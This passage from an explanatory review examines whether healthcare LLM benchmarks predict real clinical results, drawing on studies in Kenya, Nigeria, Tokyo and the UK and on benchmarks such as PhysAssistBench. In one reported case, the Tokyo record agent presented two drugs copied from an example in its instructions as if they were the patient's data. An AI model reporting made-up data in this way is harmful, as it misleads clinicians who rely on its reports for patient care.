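- The benchmark's cases resemble the hospital's own patients.
- The hospital's record system behaves like the one in the test.
- Doctors, nurses and patients use the agent's output in the way the scoring assumes.
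- The outcome that the benchmark scores stands for patients' health.

Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026) argue in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* that developers usually leave such assumptions unstated, and that this explains disappointing results in practice better than poor benchmark design does. Some evidence now exists on each assumption, but most of it comes from simpler tools than agents that read health records.

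### Do the cases resemble the clinic's patients?

Most benchmarks that test agents or treatment plans on real patients' records use data from two US hospital systems, mainly because developers can get access to it. AgentEHR, ClinEnv, RealICU and MIRA's benchmark use MIMIC, from Boston. MedAgentBench, PhysicianBench and NOHARM use data from Stanford's patients.

Patients elsewhere can be very different from MIMIC's emergency and intensive care patients. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues) reports that 60% of patients at Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, had a fever or infection and only 1.5% were over 55.

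How common a disease is also changes what an agent's diagnosis is worth. Suppose an agent recognizes 90% of malaria cases and wrongly diagnoses malaria in 10% of the patients who don't have it. If half of a benchmark's patients have malaria, 90% of the agent's malaria diagnoses are right. But Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, found malaria in only 2.6% of patients at two Nigerian clinics during the dry season. There, the same agent's malaria diagnoses would be right only 19% of the time:

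(0.9 × 0.026) / (0.9 × 0.026 + 0.1 × 0.974) = 0.19

The agent is equally skilled in both places. A benchmark whose developers chose patients by diagnosis, as MIRA's did, can't reveal this problem.

Results in clinics also depend on local habits. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) describes how Penda fitted a tool to its clinics. The team added Kenyan guidelines and Penda's own protocols to the model's instructions. In early testing, the tool issued too many urgent alerts about details missing from the patient's history. The alerts were medically reasonable, but acting on all of them would have required clinicians to document visits very differently, so the team relaxed the alert threshold.

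### Does the record system behave the same way?

Hospitals that use FHIR still differ in their codes and in which data they let software access. Masayoshi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2025) encountered such differences in *EHR-MCP*, when they connected GPT-4.1 to the records of Keio University Hospital in Tokyo using the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of giving a language model tools.

The researchers chose eight past patients who had received the antibiotic vancomycin for a resistant bloodstream infection. They gave the agent six tasks from the work of the hospital's infection control team, such as finding a patient's latest weight or estimating kidney function. The agent tried each task ten times, and the researchers compared its answers with those physicians had prepared by hand.

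GPT-4.1 always chose the right tools and was nearly perfect on simple lookups. But for one patient, it gave the wrong white blood cell count in five of the ten runs. The hardest task was counting the days of vancomycin after blood cultures turned negative, and for some patients it got this wrong every time.

These results are consistent with GPT-4.1's scores of over 90% on MedAgentBench, but Masayoshi and colleagues didn't test their agent on a benchmark for comparison. The study also included only eight patients, so an agent that made no mistakes on a task could still fail for up to 31% of similar patients. It tested only retrieval and simple calculations, and nobody used the answers to treat a patient.

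The practical obstacles the agent faced are more informative than its accuracy. Access restrictions kept it from retrieving patients' age and sex, so the researchers had to type them in. The agent also read a copy of the record that the hospital updated every 24 hours. Daily updates are good enough for reviewing last week's antibiotics, but an agent advising on the 71-year-old woman with a potassium level of 6.2 might see only yesterday's result. Once, when the antibiotic data were unavailable, the agent reported two drugs it had copied from the example in its instructions.

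*Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) reports that several open models running on local computers retrieved facts from Finnish records accurately but made some errors that mattered clinically. It recommends using such systems to support clinicians and testing them on new patients at several sites.

Running one agent at several hospitals would show how much its score depends on a particular record system. Masayoshi and colleagues expect that other hospitals could adapt their tools, but they haven't demonstrated it. AgentEHR's lower scores on MIMIC-III don't measure that dependence either, because MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV come from the same hospital.

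### Do people use the output as assumed?

Most benchmarks score the model's answer as if it were the final decision. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a person has to use that answer. In the study, 1,298 people in the UK read scenarios such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. They had to name the conditions they suspected and choose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some had help from GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The others used whatever they normally would, mostly web searches or their own knowledge.

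When the models received the scenarios directly, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in under 34.5% of cases, and the odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high for people who did not use the models. The models alone chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using them did so under 44.2% of the time, about the same as people without them.

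The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, partly because users left out symptoms. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message was incomplete. Even when the models mentioned a relevant condition, users often left it out of their answer. Choosing was hard because the models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of the suggestions were correct.

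The models' ranking also changed. Command R+ did worst when given the scenarios directly, but its conversations were the most likely to mention a relevant condition.

The participants weren't ill, and the models are old and had no access to medical records. An agent that reads the record depends less on what a patient remembers to say. But someone still has to judge its suggestions, and health professionals can find that difficult too.

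In the Nigerian study, health workers with three years of training examined patients and drafted treatment plans. A language model commented on each draft, and the worker could then revise it. A physician independently examined each patient and provided the actual treatment. The workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients, and in 95% of visits they said the model had helped them provide better care.

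Abaluck and colleagues then had GPT-5 compare each suggested change with the physician's plan. It classified 53% of the suggestions as bringing the worker's plan closer to the physician's and 35% as moving it further away. The workers followed about a third of the suggestions, and 58% of those brought the plans closer, which is only slightly better than picking at random. This comparison treats the physician's plan as correct, so some suggestions that moved away from it may have been good.

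The Kenyan clinics had nearly the opposite problem. Experts who reviewed 1,000 urgent alerts for Agweyu and colleagues considered 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The experts thought the clinician's decision on whether to follow the advice was justified in only 28% of cases.

### PhysAssistBench: can a model help a physician?

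MIRA and the agents in PhysicianBench work alone. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (Du, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents PhysAssistBench, in which a model responds to a physician's requests. The benchmark has 324 sessions of four requests each, based on MIMIC-IV patients.

The requests depend on each other, as in a real conversation. For the woman with high potassium, a physician might ask for her latest result, then "And her kidney function?", then whether she is taking her tablets. The last request might be "Given all this, order what she needs." To respond, the model can search the record and write to it through FHIR, or question the patient, whose answers the developers generated in advance. An LLM judge marks each response against several criteria.

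Claude Opus 4.7 completed the most sessions of the 14 models tested. In English, it met at least 60% of the criteria on 67.7% of requests, but it did so on all four requests in only 23.5% of sessions. When the researchers raised the threshold to 75%, it completed 8.0% of sessions.

Averaged across the models, scores depended heavily on the type of request:

| Type of request | Criteria met |
|---|---|
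| Look up one fact | 82.6% |
| Write to the record | 76.1% |
| Reason about the patient | 54.9% |
| Gather information from several sources | 47.5% |

Vague wording had a smaller effect. Across the eight models that Du and colleagues tested with both vague and fully explicit requests, phrases such as "given all this" lowered scores by 5 points on average, and other shorthand lowered them by 2 to 3 points.

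Scores were 26 points lower when the model had to interview the patient than when it needed only the record. Du and colleagues see patient communication as a bottleneck, but the interviews probably explain only part of the gap, because the record-only requests include all the single-fact lookups, which are the easiest.

A change of language alone can affect how an agent uses its tools, so an agent may perform differently in another country. With the same patients and tools, Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 22.5% of sessions in Chinese and 11.1% in English, by the 60% standard. In 23% of the requests it handled well only in Chinese, it made too few tool calls in English, skipping lookups it had made in Chinese. Du and colleagues suggest that English training text discourages models from accessing medical records.

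PhysAssistBench comes closer than most benchmarks to how hospitals are likely to use these models at first. However, its simulated physician makes four fixed requests, so it never questions a doubtful answer, ignores a good one or acts on a bad one. The benchmark measures whether a model responds well to a physician, but not whether physicians make better decisions with the model's help.

### Do better decisions make patients healthier?

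Two studies at Penda Health tested a tool called AI Consult with real patients. It runs in the background while a clinician types and uses GPT-4o to check the notes for the current visit. A green mark means no concerns, a yellow one offers advice, and a red one requires the clinician to read a warning before continuing. AI Consult doesn't search the patient's earlier records, so it is much simpler than the agents in these benchmarks.

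In the first study, Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the tool. Independent physicians reviewed notes from the visits and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with the tool. The published figures imply diagnostic errors in about 29% of visits with the tool and 35% without it, and treatment errors in about 48% and 55%. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the group with the tool and 4.3% in the other group reported not feeling better, but this difference could easily be due to chance. Staff of Penda and of OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, helped write the study.

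In the second study, Agweyu and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinicians at 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome, treatment failure within 14 days as judged by experts, occurred in 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others.

After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool. The direction of the difference probably changed because the two groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. For example, one clinic had 1,088 patients in the group with the tool and 401 in the other, while another had 90 and 585. The adjusted result is uncertain, with a plausible range from 45% lower odds to 8% higher.

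The notes improved much more clearly. In a sample of 2,000 visits, the odds that experts rated the treatment plan appropriate were 71% higher with the tool. This improvement is the headline of NIHR Birmingham BRC's news release about the trial, *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026). But the trial detected no difference in specific prescribing decisions, such as whether patients with a fever received antibiotics correctly.

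The trial could have missed a small benefit to patients, because few treatments failed in either group and the researchers had planned for a larger effect than they found. They estimate that a trial would need over 100,000 patients to detect a modest difference in deaths or hospital admissions. But the result makes a large benefit unlikely, at least in clinics that already have regular audits and training.

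The Nigerian study suggests one reason why better notes may not mean better care. Academic physicians judged the plans for 59 patients from written notes and test results. The share of plans in which they found errors fell by 16 percentage points after the health workers revised them with the model's help. When on-site physicians who had examined the same patients judged the plans, the share fell by only 4 points, which could be due to chance. Among all the patients in the blinded comparison, the on-site physicians found errors in 64% of the original plans, and the model's help reduced this by less than one point.

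Laboratory tests also showed little benefit from the model's advice. The advice led workers to add 27 tests for anemia, which found one case, and 15 for urinary tract infections, which also found one. For malaria, workers dropped 30 tests that would have been negative and one that would have been positive.

The on-site physicians weren't necessarily right. Much of the disagreement concerned patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, and the academic physicians had more training and may have better understood the long-term risks. The 59 patients also weren't a random sample. But benchmark graders, whether people or programs, have only the written record, as the academic physicians did, so they can't detect when a plan that fits the record is wrong for the patient.

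The field studies differ in what the model could read and what the researchers measured:

| Study | What the model read | Did it search the record? | Did researchers measure patients' health? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK volunteers | The user's messages | No | No, the patients were fictional |
| Nigerian clinics | A health worker's notes | No | No, a physician treated every patient |
| First Kenyan study | Notes from the current visit | No | Yes, by follow-up calls |
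| Kenyan randomized trial | Notes from the current visit | No | Yes, as treatment failure |
| Tokyo hospital | Test results and drug records | Yes | No, the cases were in the past |

### Can better benchmarks close the gap?

Raman and colleagues divide the assumptions behind a benchmark score into two kinds. Task assumptions concern the questions and conversations, so developers can address them by building a more realistic benchmark. Outcome assumptions concern what people do with the output and what happens to patients, so testing them requires studies with real users. The total gap between benchmark scores and results in clinics is roughly the sum of the gaps due to each assumption.

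They apply this to the study by Bean and colleagues, relaxing one assumption at a time:

| What the model faces | Relevant condition named | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| A complete scenario written by doctors | 95% | |
| A single question written by a user | 83% | 12 points |
| A conversation with a user | 64% | 19 points |
| A user who gives the final answer | 34% | 30 points |

By this calculation, better benchmarks could account for 31 of the 61 points. The individual figures depend on the order of the steps, and Raman and colleagues don't expect them to hold for other studies. The last 30 points show only that people often didn't pass on what the model had told them. They don't measure patients' health, since the participants were never ill.

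The other evidence that Raman and colleagues cite for a gap is weaker. Hager and colleagues' study used past records rather than a clinic. The Nigerian study has no benchmark score, so it compares different ways of judging the same care. Raman and colleagues also cite a 2026 *BMJ Open* study by Tiller and colleagues, without discussing its results. That study audits the accuracy, references and readability of output on topics prone to medical misinformation, but from chatbots, not agents that read records.

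Critics of Raman and colleagues can point out that benchmarks have driven much of the progress in machine learning, and that more capable models may eventually work well in real clinics. Raman and colleagues reply that no benchmark can fully reproduce how patients behave, whereas a coding test can closely reproduce a programmer's work.

The case for better benchmarks is stronger for record-reading agents than for chatbots. Developers can test an agent on real records from several hospitals, including their missing and duplicate entries, and use requests that doctors typed. These changes would reduce the gap between benchmark and clinical performance without requiring a clinical trial.

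Simulating the people involved is harder. When Bean and colleagues replaced their participants with language models, the simulated users did better than the real ones, and the two groups' results were only weakly related. A benchmark with long simulated conversations can therefore still misrepresent how people will use an agent. Developers could check for this by having real clinicians work through a sample of the same cases.

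Raman and colleagues also propose that developers publish a "BenchmarkCard", which states who wrote the cases, whether they contain all the necessary information, whether the model's output counts as the final decision and what outcome the benchmark measures. A hospital could compare the card with how it plans to use the agent. For PhysicianBench, the card would state that the agent's orders are final. A hospital where doctors approve every order would then know it needs separate evidence on how often they catch the agent's mistakes. Nobody has yet tested whether such cards improve hospitals' decisions.

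### What evidence does clinical use require?

The answer depends on what the agent may do. Ye, Dineen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy*, distinguish four levels:

| Level | What the system may do | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Explain medicine in general terms | Whether its statements are accurate |
| 1 | Extract and summarize information from records | Whether its output is complete and matches the source |
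| 2 | Recommend a diagnosis or treatment | Whether its reasoning is sound and its confidence justified |
| 3 | Prepare orders for a person to approve | Whether it uses tools safely and leaves a trail that others can check |

Each level also requires the evidence needed for the levels below it. The agent in Tokyo worked at level 1, so its results provide little evidence about whether it could recommend treatment. The highest level on the scale is for supervised agents, but PhysicianBench lets an agent place orders without approval. A high score on PhysicianBench would not be enough to justify letting an agent do this in a hospital.

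US and EU law also treat software differently depending on its role. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempted some decision-support software from US regulation as a medical device. One condition is that health professionals can review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software. An agent that places orders by itself would be hard to fit into that exemption. The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 requires a clinical evaluation of medical devices, which include software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment, but neither law sets a minimum benchmark score.

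Hospitals can gather some evidence without putting patients at risk by running a "silent" trial, in which a system processes real cases as they arrive but clinicians don't see its output. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) recommends this as an intermediate step for LLM judges, and it would suit record-reading agents equally well. The trial would test the agent on the hospital's own patients and live record system, including late results and missing permissions. The agent also couldn't use documents written later in a case, such as the discharge summary.

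A silent trial can't show how doctors would respond to the agent or whether patients would recover sooner. Answering those questions requires a trial in which clinicians use it. If researchers recorded several agents' benchmark scores and then tested the agents this way, they could also find out whether higher-scoring agents did more for patients.
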